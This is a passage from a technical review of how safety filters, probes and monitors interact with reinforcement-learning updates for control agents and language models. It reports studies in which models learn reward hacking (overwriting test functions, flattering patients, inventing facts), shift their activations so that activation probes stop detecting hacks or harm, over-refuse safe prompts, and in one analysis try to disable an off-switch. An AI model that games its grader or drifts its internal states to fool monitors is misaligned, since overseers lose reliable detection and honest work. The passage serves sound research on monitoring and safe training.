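Here x is the state of the system and s expresses the safety limits. The paper assumes that the set of safe commands is convex, so only one safe command is nearest to u. A small change in u usually produces a small change in this projected command, so the filter has a gradient. A differentiable projection layer computes the gradient by differentiating the conditions that the solution of the minimisation problem must satisfy.

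A team can treat this filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, the policy proposes u and learns only from the reward that follows. In the second, the policy outputs the safe command, and the gradient passes back through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable long-run reward is the same either way, though for some algorithms the policy learns differently.

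For stochastic policies with a state-value baseline, even the learning is the same in both arrangements. Projection moves all the probability outside the safe set onto its boundary, and in general no formula gives the log-probability of the projected command. Gros and colleagues showed earlier that the update remains unbiased if it uses the log-probability of the raw command instead. The advantage depends on the observed rewards and a value function of the state alone, so it is also the same in both arrangements. If both start from the same parameters, every update is therefore identical, and none uses the slope of the projection.

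A deterministic policy outputs one command for each state and learns by following the gradient of a critic, a learned, differentiable network that estimates a command's long-run reward. Suppose a command has two coordinates and the only safety limit is that the first must not exceed 1. The filter turns both (1.4, 0.3) and (2, 0.3) into (1, 0.3). If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the critic rates commands before they are filtered. Both commands earn the same reward, so an accurate critic is flat along the first coordinate above 1, and the policy has no gradient to move it back towards the safe set. This aliasing, in which different commands become the same filtered command, stalled some of Kushwaha and Biron's runs.

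With the filter in the policy, the critic rates only safe commands and keeps its slope. But the gradient then has to pass back through the projection. In the example, moving the first coordinate of an unsafe command doesn't move the projected command at all, while moving the second coordinate moves it one for one. The Jacobian, the table of these slopes, is therefore

| | Raw coordinate 1 | Raw coordinate 2 |
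| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe coordinate 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe coordinate 2 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix is rank-deficient, so it sets the gradient to zero in some directions. At a corner of the safe set, where two limits apply at once, it can set both coordinates to zero. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this does more harm than the flat critic. A critic is perfectly flat only if it has learned the values perfectly, and an approximate one may keep a helpful slope. The Jacobian's zeros are exact and affect every update on an unsafe command.

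When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a proportional penalty, w‖u − Φ(x, u)‖², from the reward, which restores the critic's slope. This doesn't fix the problem when the filter is part of the policy, because the gradient still has to pass through the filter's Jacobian. Earlier work instead added the squared distance directly to the policy's loss. That moves an unsafe command only to the edge of the safe set and doesn't account for later consequences. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second critic that estimates the total future penalty for a raw command. Its gradient bypasses the projection, so it can move a command into the interior of the safe set.

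They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles and managing a building's battery and heat pump. They used TD3 as the deterministic algorithm and A2C as the stochastic one, with seven training runs per setting. For the remedies, they tried four values of the weight w, from 0.1 to 2. The table gives TD3's mean return with the best weight for each remedy, and values closer to zero are better.

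| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Environment, with penalty | Policy, with distance loss | Policy, with penalty critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

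Without a remedy, differentiating through the filter was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several runs failed to converge. With a remedy, the approach with the filter in the policy caught up, and in the paper's statistical tests at least one of its two improved versions matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task. However, TD3 with the filter in the policy took about 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train, depending mostly on how hard the projection was to solve.

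With A2C, the two arrangements gave the same results, as the proof implies. The penalty mattered far more than the filter's position. On the pendulum, it improved the mean return from −177 to −25 at the best penalty weight. On the navigation task, every remedy made A2C slightly worse, because the best commands lie close to the unsafe region and a penalty for touching the boundary conflicts with the task.

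The result for stochastic policies carries over most readily to RLHF. Markgraf and colleagues leave PPO out of their proof, but the reasoning doesn't depend on numeric commands. If a whole response counts as one action, the reward, the baseline and the raw response's log-probability are the same whether the filter is treated as the last stage of the policy or the first stage of the environment. Choosing one view over the other therefore can't improve the gradient, as long as the update uses the raw response's probability.

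The projection has no such counterpart, because a blocked response has no nearest safe neighbour for the filter to send. A projection loses the gradient in only some directions, while a fixed refusal loses it in all of them. Token masks come closer to a projection, because the permitted tokens keep differentiable probabilities. The proportional penalty and the penalty critic both need a measure of the correction's size. The amount by which the classifier's score exceeds the threshold is an imperfect substitute because it reflects the classifier's confidence, so a draft that needs one sentence removed may score as high as one that is harmful throughout.

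### Training against a classifier that reads activations

A language model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text, are continuous and need no relaxation. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that detects a concept such as harmfulness in them. For a fixed text, the activations change smoothly with the model's parameters, and so does the probe's score before any threshold. A team can therefore add the score to the training loss and backpropagate through it.

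Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write out what this does to the gradient. Let c(y) be the cost that the probe assigns to a response, read from the activations of the policy under training. The gradient of the expected cost is

∇E[c(y)] = E[c(y) ∇ log π(y | x)] + E[∇c(y)]

The first term is the policy gradient, which makes responses the filter penalizes less likely. The second term appears whenever the filter depends on the parameters being trained, and it changes the score of a response the model has already written. Reward shaping, which subtracts the probe's score from the reward and blocks the gradient through it, keeps only the first term. A direct loss penalty uses the second, with or without the first.

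Leaving out the second term makes the gradient inexact, but including it lets the model lower the score by changing the activations that the probe reads, without changing what it writes. Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches in an arithmetic game, where Qwen3.5-9B could find a target number honestly or open a file that its instructions told it to leave alone. Ordinary GRPO raised the rate of opening the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Every method that penalised a probe-like score suppressed the behaviour, with or without gradients through the score. But after 150 updates with gradients through the score, the probe's balanced accuracy on held-out examples had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The other versions kept it between 0.87 and 0.90.

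The same group used a harmfulness probe to train Mistral-7B, and a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed, to avoid harmful answers. When gradients passed through the probe, its AUROC (1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when the probe supplied a reward instead. Newly trained linear probes could still detect harmfulness in the models on which the original had failed, so the models still contained that information.

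Reward shaping also reduced harmful answers more than the direct penalty did in this experiment. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the average harmfulness score fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 with a reward from a frozen copy of the model, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 under the direct penalty. The two methods used different probes as well as different gradients, so the gap can't be attributed to the gradient alone. The reward-trained models also refused more safe prompts, 14% to 20% compared with 2% to 10% under the direct penalty. In longer runs they drifted into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which score low on harm. Keeping gradients out of the probe protects the probe, but training can still over-optimise the text. Each setting was run only once.

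Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) ran the comparison for longer and with three random seeds in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on coding problems whose automatic grader had loopholes that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. They used monitors to flag this behaviour, known as reward hacking, from the model's activations. They built the monitors on the original model and kept them fixed for 720 training steps, twice the length of the original training run.

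In the shaping runs, each flagged token received a reward penalty of 4, and a heavily flagged response lost its 4-point bonus for passing the tests. No gradient passed through the monitor. With either a linear probe or the group's own monitor, a small network that tracks activations over time, hacking stayed near zero in all three seeds. The models also solved more held-out problems honestly than models trained without a monitor. Shaping failed with one cruder monitor, which compared activations with the average difference between hacking and honest text. That monitor also flagged ordinary text, and the run stopped at step 90 after the reward fell to zero.

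For the direct penalties, Ustaomeroglu and Qu added the monitor's score to the loss and let the gradient pass through the frozen monitor into the model. They tried four monitors with three seeds each and set the penalty's weight so that its gradient was about as large as the ordinary training gradient. Some of these penalties held hacking down for roughly the first 300 steps, but 10 of the 12 runs eventually failed. The researchers also passed 278 known examples of hacking through the models from all 12 runs at step 720. No monitor flagged any of them at its original threshold, even in the two runs where hacking had stayed low. After reward shaping, the monitors still flagged nearly all of the examples.

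One of the failed monitors still ranked hacking tokens above honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993, but its scores had shifted below the alarm threshold. Recalibrating the threshold or updating the monitor during training might therefore make the direct penalty work, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test either.

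## Which text and whose probabilities enter the update

The score-function estimator works with any filter as long as the update uses the log-probability of the text that the policy sampled. Training code can easily break this condition, since teams often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. If the filter runs in the first program, the second may receive only the filter's output and treat a stock refusal as the policy's own sample. The code raises no error because a language model assigns some probability to any text.

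### Relabelled samples

In the earlier three-response example, the policy writes the unsafe answer U 50% of the time, its own refusal N 20% of the time and the safe partial answer H 30% of the time. If the code stores each blocked U as a refusal, the record contains N 70% of the time, H 30% of the time and U never. Let μ be the distribution of recorded responses and A the advantage. The expected push on the logit of response k is then

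push on k = μ(k) A(k) − π(k) Σⱼ μ(j) A(j)

The refusal still has an advantage of +0.09, and H has one of −0.21. The sum is 0.7 × 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.21 = 0, so the pushes are 0 on U, +0.063 on N and −0.063 on H. The update never pushes the unsafe answer down directly, however harmful it is.

U does lose probability indirectly, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. If the policy follows this update in small steps until H falls to 5%, U drops from 50% to about 35% and N rises to about 60%. Under the correct gradient, U rose to 79%. The mistake produces a safer model in this example, which makes it harder to notice. But the update doesn't follow the gradient of the expected reward, and the outcome depends on the baseline.

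Adding a constant c to every advantage adds c(μ(k) − π(k)) to each push. With correct records, μ equals π and this term is zero. With relabelled records, the term is −0.5c for U and +0.5c for N. A baseline that is 0.1 too low therefore lowers the push on U by 0.05, and one that is 0.1 too high raises it by 0.05, even with the same responses and rewards.

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) write the same drift as a gradient for language models trained on automatically checked answers in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. On average, a constant advantage c moves the policy along −c∇KL(μ‖π). A positive c moves the policy towards μ, the distribution that produced the records, and a negative c moves it away. For relabelled refusals, μ is the filter's output, so the update imitates the filter only when the average advantage is positive. Training on the refusals as demonstrations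 avoids this dependence on the baseline.

Control researchers have long had to choose which action to record. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes two common ways to handle a command that exceeds its permitted range. Updating on the original command adds unnecessary noise, while updating on the clipped command is off-policy, meaning the data come from a different distribution than the policy being updated.

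The choice also matters for algorithms that learn the value of each action. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, summarises Langlois and Everitt's analysis of SARSA, which updates an action's value using the reward and the value of the next action. If the record contains the action the agent chose, SARSA does not account for overrides. If it contains the modified action, SARSA accounts for overrides at later steps but not for the override's effect on the current step, and the agent tries to disable its off-switch. A single response to a prompt has no later steps, so this risk applies to language models mainly when they act over many turns.

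### The score of a delivered refusal

It is possible to update on the delivered text correctly, using the total probability that the filter delivers it. Let d be the delivered text and P(d) the sum of π(y | x) over every raw response y that the filter turns into d. Differentiating the logarithm of that sum gives

∇ log P(d) = Σ [π(y | x) / P(d)] ∇ log π(y | x), summed over every y with f(y) = d

The fraction is the probability that y was the raw response, given that the filter delivered d. The correct score of a delivered refusal is therefore a weighted average of the scores of the raw responses that lead to it. In the example, P(d) is 0.7, so U's score has a weight of 5/7 and N's has a weight of 2/7. The average is +0.214 for U's logit, +0.086 for N's and −0.3 for H's. Relabelling uses N's score alone, which is −0.5, +0.8 and −0.3 for the same logits.

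The correct score gives the same expected pushes as the raw responses: +0.045 on U, +0.018 on N and −0.063 on H. It fixes the bookkeeping but not the credit problem, because U still gets the largest upward push.

Its advantage is lower noise. Eisenach and colleagues prove that replacing the raw action's score with the delivered action's score leaves the gradient's average unchanged and never increases its variance. In the three-response example, the replacement cuts the variance by about a third. They tested this on a navigation task and on the game *King of Glory*, where the policy outputs a vector but the environment uses only its direction. The variance fell by roughly half, and the agents learned faster.

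A team cannot add up a language model's probabilities for every draft that the filter would block. It could estimate the average score from the blocked drafts it has sampled, but this gives the same result as the ordinary update. Suppose five of the eight drafts in a group are replaced by the same refusal. All five have the same advantage, and five times their average score is the sum of their scores, which the ordinary update already uses. Storing the raw drafts and their log-probabilities is therefore enough. The KL penalty also needs the raw draft, since otherwise it restrains the probability of the refusal instead of the probability of the text that the policy wrote.

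### Why importance weights do not repair the record

The usual correction for off-policy data is an importance weight, π(k)/μ(k), which reduces the influence of responses that appear in the data more often than the policy would write them. The refusal gets a weight of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and H gets 0.3/0.3 = 1. With these weights, the recorded refusals count as much as the 20% that the policy would write, but U cannot be reweighted because it does not appear in the record.

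| What enters the update | Push on U | Push on N | Push on H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw response's score | +0.045 | +0.018 | −0.063 |
| Delivered refusal's correct score | +0.045 | +0.018 | −0.063 |
| Refusal relabelled as N | 0 | +0.063 | −0.063 |
| Relabelled, with importance weights | +0.0225 | +0.027 | −0.0495 |

Importance weights should average 1. Here they average 0.7 × 0.2/0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, and the missing half is U's probability. The weighted update is the exact gradient for a different problem, one in which U's reward always equals the baseline. With a baseline of 0.51, that reward is above the average for the other two responses, so U gets a push of +0.0225. With a baseline of 0, the push is −0.105. The weights can't supply U's actual reward, which never enters the data.

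In general, the sampler must be able to produce everything the policy can produce. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, rely on this condition to bound how much a language model improves when it trains on responses from an older version of itself. They switched off one form of restricted sampling in their experiments because it can violate the condition.

Some training code can hide the fault. If the trainer uses the same model to compute the "old" probability from the stored text, the old and new probabilities are equal at the first update, so their ratio is exactly 1 and the logged importance weights look normal.

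### Forbidding tokens during sampling

A filter that forbids tokens creates a similar mismatch within a response. Let ℓₖ be the logit of token k. With the forbidden tokens' logits at minus infinity, the softmax renormalises over the rest:

π′(k) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), with j running over the permitted tokens

A forbidden token k has π′(k) = 0. If the sampler picks token a, the gradient of log π′(a) with respect to the logits has the usual softmax form with π′ in place of π, so it is 0 for the logit of every forbidden token.

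In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) consider four equally likely actions. Without a mask, sampling the first action gives a gradient of (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the mask forbids the third action, each remaining action has probability one-third, and the gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). They prove that this is the exact policy gradient for the masked policy π′, as long as the code uses π′ for both sampling and the update.

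Masking is called "naive" when the code samples with the mask but updates without it. Suppose there are four equally likely actions, one of them forbidden, and every action earns a reward of 1 with no baseline, so there is nothing to learn. On average, the naive update still raises each permitted logit by 0.083 and lowers the forbidden one by 0.25. If every reward is −1, the forbidden logit rises by 0.25. Relabelled refusals cause the same drift.

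Huang and Ontañón compared these options using PPO in a small real-time strategy game where an agent had to harvest resources. Their mask removed invalid choices of which unit to command and which to attack, but not every invalid move. The alternative let the agent try invalid moves and subtracted a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 from its reward. The table averages four runs, and "solving" means reaching a score of 40.

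| Map size | Score with the best penalty | Training needed to solve, correct mask | Training needed to solve, naive mask | Score after removing the correct mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 8.7% | 11.7% | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 11.1% | 14.0% | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 11.5% | 30.6% | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 18.4% | 49.1% | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. On the largest, a random choice of unit is valid about once in 288 tries, so the agent rarely received any reward to learn from. A language model can usually produce many acceptable responses from the start, so this result probably applies only to prompts where the filter blocks nearly everything.

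Naive masking eventually did well on this simple task and scored higher on the smallest map, 59.6 compared with 40. But it changed the policy far more at each update and took longer to solve the task. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) later tried both versions on the full game, which also involves building units and fighting an opponent, and the correct version was clearly better.

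The last column shows a drawback of correct masking. With the mask off, the agents selected an invalid unit 64 to 165 times per episode, in episodes of at most 200 steps. The gradient on a forbidden logit is zero, so training with a mask never directly trains the policy to avoid forbidden actions. A language model trained behind a banned-word list could likewise keep its tendency to use those words, and the tendency would reappear if a developer removed the list.

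### Truncated sampling in language-model training

The naive version of masking has reappeared in reinforcement learning for language models, usually for reasons unrelated to safety. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both renormalise the probabilities of the tokens they keep, as a safety mask does. If the training program computes log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary, it updates a different distribution from the one that generated the text.

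Top-p sampling excludes extremely improbable tokens, which would otherwise become training targets. But this truncation can leave the old and new policies choosing from different sets of tokens, which breaks the assumptions behind importance sampling and destabilises training. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) therefore stores each truncation mask at sampling time and applies it to the policy during training. DeepSeek-AI found that top-p sampling with stored masks kept the model's language consistent during reinforcement learning.

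Replaying a mask removes the mismatch but does not always give an exact gradient. A list of banned words stays the same throughout an update, but the top-k set depends on the policy's logits, so treating the stored set as fixed omits the effect of tokens entering or leaving it as the parameters change.

Wang and colleagues measured how leaving the mask out affects entropy, which falls as a policy concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. They proved that when the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens, a positive constant advantage lowers entropy and a negative one raises it, to first order in the size of the update.

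A constant offset can remain in GRPO's per-token advantages even though the advantages add up to zero within each group of responses. A common form of the loss applies a response's advantage to each of its tokens, which gives long responses more weight. If the long responses are mostly failures, the average advantage per token is negative.

The group's main experiments trained Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics problems, sampling with top-k at 20 and then top-p at 0.95. About 30% of responses reached the length limit. One rule counted unfinished responses as failures and gave an average advantage of −0.08 per token. The other rule included them in the baseline but left them out of the update, and gave an average of +0.30. The table shows the change in entropy per training step, in thousandths of a nat (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

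| Sampling and training | Unfinished responses left out | Unfinished responses counted as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated sampling, no correction | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| Truncated sampling, mask applied in training | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| No truncation | −0.4 | −1.1 |

Neither rule changed entropy much when sampling was not truncated or when training applied the truncation mask. When sampling was truncated but training did not apply the mask, entropy rose under one rule and fell under the other.

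Importance weights barely helped, leaving 98% of the gap between the two rules in the experiment. For every token that the sampler keeps, the ratio of the full probability to the truncated one equals the total probability of the kept set, which averaged 0.99 in these runs. The weights therefore shrink the drift by only about 1%. Making four clipped PPO-style updates per batch enlarged the gap about sevenfold.

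In longer runs that counted unfinished responses as failures and applied no correction, entropy rose from 0.30 nats to more than 0.5 by step 17. The model solved 45.8% of held-out problems before this training, 28.1% after 25 steps and none after 50. With the mask applied in training, entropy was between 0.21 and 0.26 after 100 steps, and accuracy was about 69%.

The group also trained a 9B reasoning model for ten steps. Its accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3% without the correction and rose to 84.2% with it. The model had already trained for 20 steps with the mismatch, so part of that gain may be recovery from earlier damage.

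To find out how common the problem is, Wang and colleagues examined 19 trainers in 18 software frameworks, three inference engines, and 123 technical reports and public recipes. They did not count 18 of the reports and recipes, which they had collected specifically from frameworks that truncate by default. Of the remaining 105, 50 did not disclose how they sampled during training. Seven of the 55 that did (13%) had an uncorrected mismatch, five from truncation and two from a sampling temperature that the training program did not apply. Most reports on large models were among the 50, so the 13% describes public recipes and is weak evidence of the leading companies' practice.

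Most of the trainers do not truncate by default, so the mismatch arises when a user turns truncation on or inherits it from a model's settings. Several frameworks added corrections only in 2026. For example, prime-rl replays masks automatically, SkyRL offers replay as an option, and torchtitan rejects truncated sampling. ROLL truncates by default and has no correction.

A safety mask could cause a larger drift than any of these settings. Top-p at 0.95 discards at most 5% of the probability at each step, but a safety mask might discard most of it on a harmful prompt. If the code leaves the mask out of the update, a constant advantage c pushes each forbidden logit by −c times that token's probability, so a negative c makes the forbidden tokens more likely. The rule about entropy may not apply, because a safety mask can remove the most probable tokens and leave improbable ones.

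Training requires a fuller record when a filter deletes text and resumes generation, as the backtracking decoder in *Don't Say It!* does. Suppose the model starts with token A 60% of the time and B 40%, and half of the attempts that start with A complete a forbidden word. In those cases the decoder replaces A with B, so the final text starts with A only 30% of the time.

Storing only the final text and the mask is not enough in this case. If every response earns a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, the average update should be zero, but the average update computed from that record is −0.12 on A's logit. It becomes zero if the update also includes the log-probabilities of the deleted tokens, because the policy sampled those too.

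## Dropping or resampling blocked responses

A team can also keep blocked drafts out of the update. With screening, the training code samples a group of responses, drops those that the filter blocks and trains on the rest. With resampling, it keeps sampling until enough responses pass. Neither method scores a refusal that the policy did not write, so an unsafe draft can no longer earn a refusal's reward. But blocked drafts also get no penalty, so the policy can keep writing them.

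### The objective that ignores blocked responses

Let Z be the probability that a response to the prompt passes the filter. Among the responses that reach the update, a passing response y has probability π(y | x)/Z. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, give the same formula for a control agent that resamples until its shield accepts an action. Both methods therefore serve the expected reward among passing responses, which J stands for from here on:

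J = Σ [π(y | x) / Z] R(x, y), summed over every y that passes

The logarithm of π/Z is log π − log Z, so the gradient is

∇J = E[(R(x, y) − J)(∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log Z)]

where E averages over passing responses only. The term ∇ log Z is the same for every response, and R − J averages zero, so their product also averages zero. That leaves

∇J = E[(R(x, y) − J) ∇ log π(y | x)]

The team can use the policy's ordinary log-probabilities without knowing Z, as long as the baseline is the mean reward of the passing responses.

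In the three-response example, the filter blocks the unsafe answer U, so Z is 0.5. The model's own refusal N makes up 40% of the passing responses, and the safe partial answer H the other 60%. Their mean reward is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the advantage is +0.18 for N and −0.12 for H. The expected pushes on the logits are 0 for U, +0.072 for N and −0.072 for H.

Dropping blocked responses and resampling them push the model in the same direction on average, but they can weight prompts differently. Resampling fills every group, so each prompt counts equally. Dropping also weights prompts equally, apart from small-group effects, if the code divides by the number of responses that pass the filter. If it divides by the original group size, prompts with many blocked responses count for less.

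J does not reward the policy for passing the filter. If the probability of every passing response doubles, Z doubles too and J stays the same. A policy that passes 1% of the time can have the same J as one that passes 99% of the time.

U's probability still changes in the example as those of N and H change. If the policy follows the gradient in small steps, U first rises to about 50.5%, then falls to about 35% by the time H reaches 5%. That is much better than the 79% it reached when U earned the refusal's reward. But U falls only because N gains more probability than H loses, which the objective does not ensure.

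### How the baseline changes the chance of passing

With some other baseline b, the average update is

E[(R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)] = ∇J + (J − b) ∇ log Z

The extra term appears because the gradients of log π average ∇ log Z, rather than zero, once the blocked responses are removed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for answers that an automatic checker marks right or wrong, where the average gradient over correct answers equals the gradient of the log-probability of a correct answer.

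In ordinary RLHF, the baseline b affects only the noise, but with screening or resampling it also affects what the model learns. Training makes passing more likely if b is below J, the average reward of passing responses, and less likely if b is above J. Dropping a response has the same effect as keeping it with a reward equal to the baseline, since its advantage would be zero. With b = J, the update therefore treats a blocked draft as if it were as good as the average passing response.

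| Baseline | Push on U | Push on N | Push on H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51, mean including the filter's refusals | +0.045 | +0.054 | −0.099 |
| 0.42, mean of passing responses | 0 | +0.072 | −0.072 |
| 0.21, mean with blocked drafts counted as 0 | −0.105 | +0.114 | −0.009 |
| 0, no baseline | −0.21 | +0.156 | +0.054 |

The mistake in the top row is easy to make. The code drops blocked drafts from the loss but still counts the replacement refusals' rewards in the group mean. The update then makes the unsafe answer more likely, even though the loss excludes it. PPO's value function can cause the same error if it is trained on delivered responses that include the filter's refusals.

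A team could set a low baseline to make passing more likely, but this works poorly when almost no responses pass. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that averaging over the successes in a group of N samples gives only the first N terms of an infinite series for the gradient of the log-probability. With eight samples and a 1% chance of passing, this estimate averages about 8% of the full gradient, because 92% of groups contain no passing response.

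Yang and colleagues warn that resampling can lead to a suboptimal policy when the update uses the unfiltered log-probability, because the update then changes a different policy from the one that acts. For a single response, the two updates differ on average by (J − b) ∇ log Z, so setting the baseline b to J removes the difference. When each action or token in a sequence is filtered, each step has its own Z and would need its own baseline.

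Their own method estimates how safe every available action is, including those a shield would reject, and adds a term to the gradient that makes safe behaviour more likely. They tested it in three simulated games with five runs per setting. With accurate sensors, it produced 25.7% fewer violations than a resampling shield, and 10.8% fewer than the same method without the safety term. In the car-racing game, the resampling shield led to 18% more violations than training without a shield, because its sensors did not account for the car's inertia. A team can't list every response a language model might write, so the nearest equivalent is to penalise the blocked drafts the model has already produced.

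### What the dropped samples cost

Screening shrinks the groups. When the filter blocks 90% of responses, 43% of groups of eight lose every response, as calculated earlier, and another 38% keep exactly one. A lone response's reward equals the group mean, so its advantage is zero. Only the remaining 19% of groups can contribute to training through the reward.

Small groups also make GRPO's division by the standard deviation unstable. When only two responses pass the filter and their rewards differ, their advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference.

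Resampling keeps the groups full but takes an average of 1/Z drafts for each one that passes, where Z is the chance that a draft passes the filter. A group of eight takes about 80 drafts when the filter blocks nine in ten, and about 800 when it blocks 99 in 100. In practice, a team has to cap the number of attempts and give up on some prompts.

Mathematics training uses a related method called dynamic sampling, which drops whole prompts instead of single responses. *DAPO* (2025) discards a prompt if the model's answers are all right or all wrong, then samples more prompts until the batch is full. The discarded prompts contribute no gradient, and removing them let the model reach the same performance faster. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that generating the discarded answers still takes compute. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to three to nine times more samples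 per batch. The team saved the usable surplus for the next batch, and correcting for the slightly older policy that had generated it made little difference.

Dynamic sampling also changes which prompts the model learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size almost guarantees that the hardest prompts yield no signal, so training favours prompts of medium difficulty. The method gives harder prompts more samples, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

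*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a different criticism. It proves that on hard prompts, dropping uniform groups enlarges the average advantage of wrong answers more than that of correct ones, and concludes that the model learns to avoid its observed errors instead of strengthening rare successes. That conclusion seems too strong because the dropped groups had zero advantages, so removing them changes how much a prompt counts but not the direction in which its remaining groups push the policy.

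Keeping blocked responses in the update may discourage harmless responses too. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) studied control agents that try invalid actions and learn from the results. Lowering an action's probability where it is invalid can also lower it in situations the agent has not yet visited where the action is valid, because the network uses the same features for both. In a language model, a penalty on unsafe answers about medicines could similarly discourage harmless answers about medicines. Screening out blocked responses avoids this but, like masking invalid actions, leaves the unsafe behaviour in place.

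### Screening compared with penalties

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared the two approaches on the language model Qwen3-4B. They wanted to prevent reward hacking rather than harmful content. They trained the model using GRPO, with 16 responses to each of 16 prompts per step, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

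Each of the three environments had a flaw that rewarded the wrong behaviour. In the coding environment, a solution could replace the function that ran the tests. In medical chat, the model earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. In biography writing, the reward gave double weight to the amount of detail, so the model could score higher by inventing facts.

The experiments used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe that read the activations of the model in training, and the other was a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, that judged the text. The probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception, sycophancy or hallucination, depending on the environment. The judge's instructions described reward hacking in general but not the specific flaw.

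Most of the comparisons used the coding environment, where a correct solution earned 3 points and code that compiled earned another 0.5. Wong and colleagues counted a run as a failure if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if the model's answers degenerated, with the share of correct ones falling below half its original level. They used each monitor in three ways:

- Screening dropped flagged responses from the group's mean and standard deviation and from the policy-gradient loss, but kept the KL penalty on them.
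- A thresholded penalty subtracted a fixed amount, normally 3 points, from each flagged response.
- A graded penalty grew with the monitor's score, so even a mildly suspicious response lost something.

With the standard thresholded penalty, policies still learned to hack in most runs, whether the monitor was a probe or a judge. They learned to exploit the monitors' errors. In the probe runs, they first exploited errors the probe had from the start. Later their activations also changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have using the original model's activations. Wong and colleagues call this change representation drift.

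Screening completely prevented the drift in the probe runs. A penalty rewards the policy for lowering the probe's score, while a screened response adds no reward signal, so the update contains less information about what the probe detects. Screening did not stop hacking in those runs, however, because the policy could still exploit the probe's existing errors. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

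When penalties were larger relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps, runs hacked less often (correlation −0.65), but the probe's scores drifted more (correlation −0.24, on a measure where more negative values mean more drift). Penalties that were small or rarely triggered did not reduce hacking.

With the strongest graded penalty, at twice the usual weight, 40% of runs degenerated. The average penalty was then close to the reward for a correct answer, so the monitor's score mattered more than solving the problem. Typically, most responses in a group were penalized, but a few useless ones avoided the penalty. GRPO reinforced these because they scored above the group's mean. Degeneration was rare overall, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 runs.

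A penalty can also damage a monitor even when the model's answers look fine. In one run, the team set the probe's threshold low enough to flag about 60% of responses at the start. The model never started hacking, but in a test afterwards, the probe caught only 48% of known hacks, down from 89%. This conflicts with Ustaomeroglu and Qu's result, in which most monitors still flagged nearly all known hacks after training with reward penalties. The two studies used different models, monitors and penalties, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

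The clearest evidence against relying on screening alone comes from runs with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues dropped every response that met their definition of a hack, yet the model still learned to hack in four of ten seeds. A response counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Responses that replaced the tests but solved the problem anyway stayed in the update and earned full reward. Reinforcing them made the model more likely to replace the tests in general, and nothing in the update made hacks less likely.

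A safety filter could fail in the same way. If it removes only responses that give complete instructions for something dangerous, training still reinforces helpful responses that stop just short of that, which could make the complete instructions more likely too.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping correct labels. The simulated monitors' errors had no pattern, so the policy could not learn to exploit them. When used as penalties, the 90% and 70% monitors prevented hacking and preserved coding performance as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate in tests before training.

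The paper explains the result for the 90% monitor by comparing average rewards. A hack earned 3.5 points before the penalty and lost 3 of them nine times in ten, so it averaged 0.8. An honest attempt averaged about 1.25, based on a 35% success rate and a 10% chance of a false alarm. The other rows in the table use the same calculation for the 70% monitor and for the real monitors' results on test data from before training.

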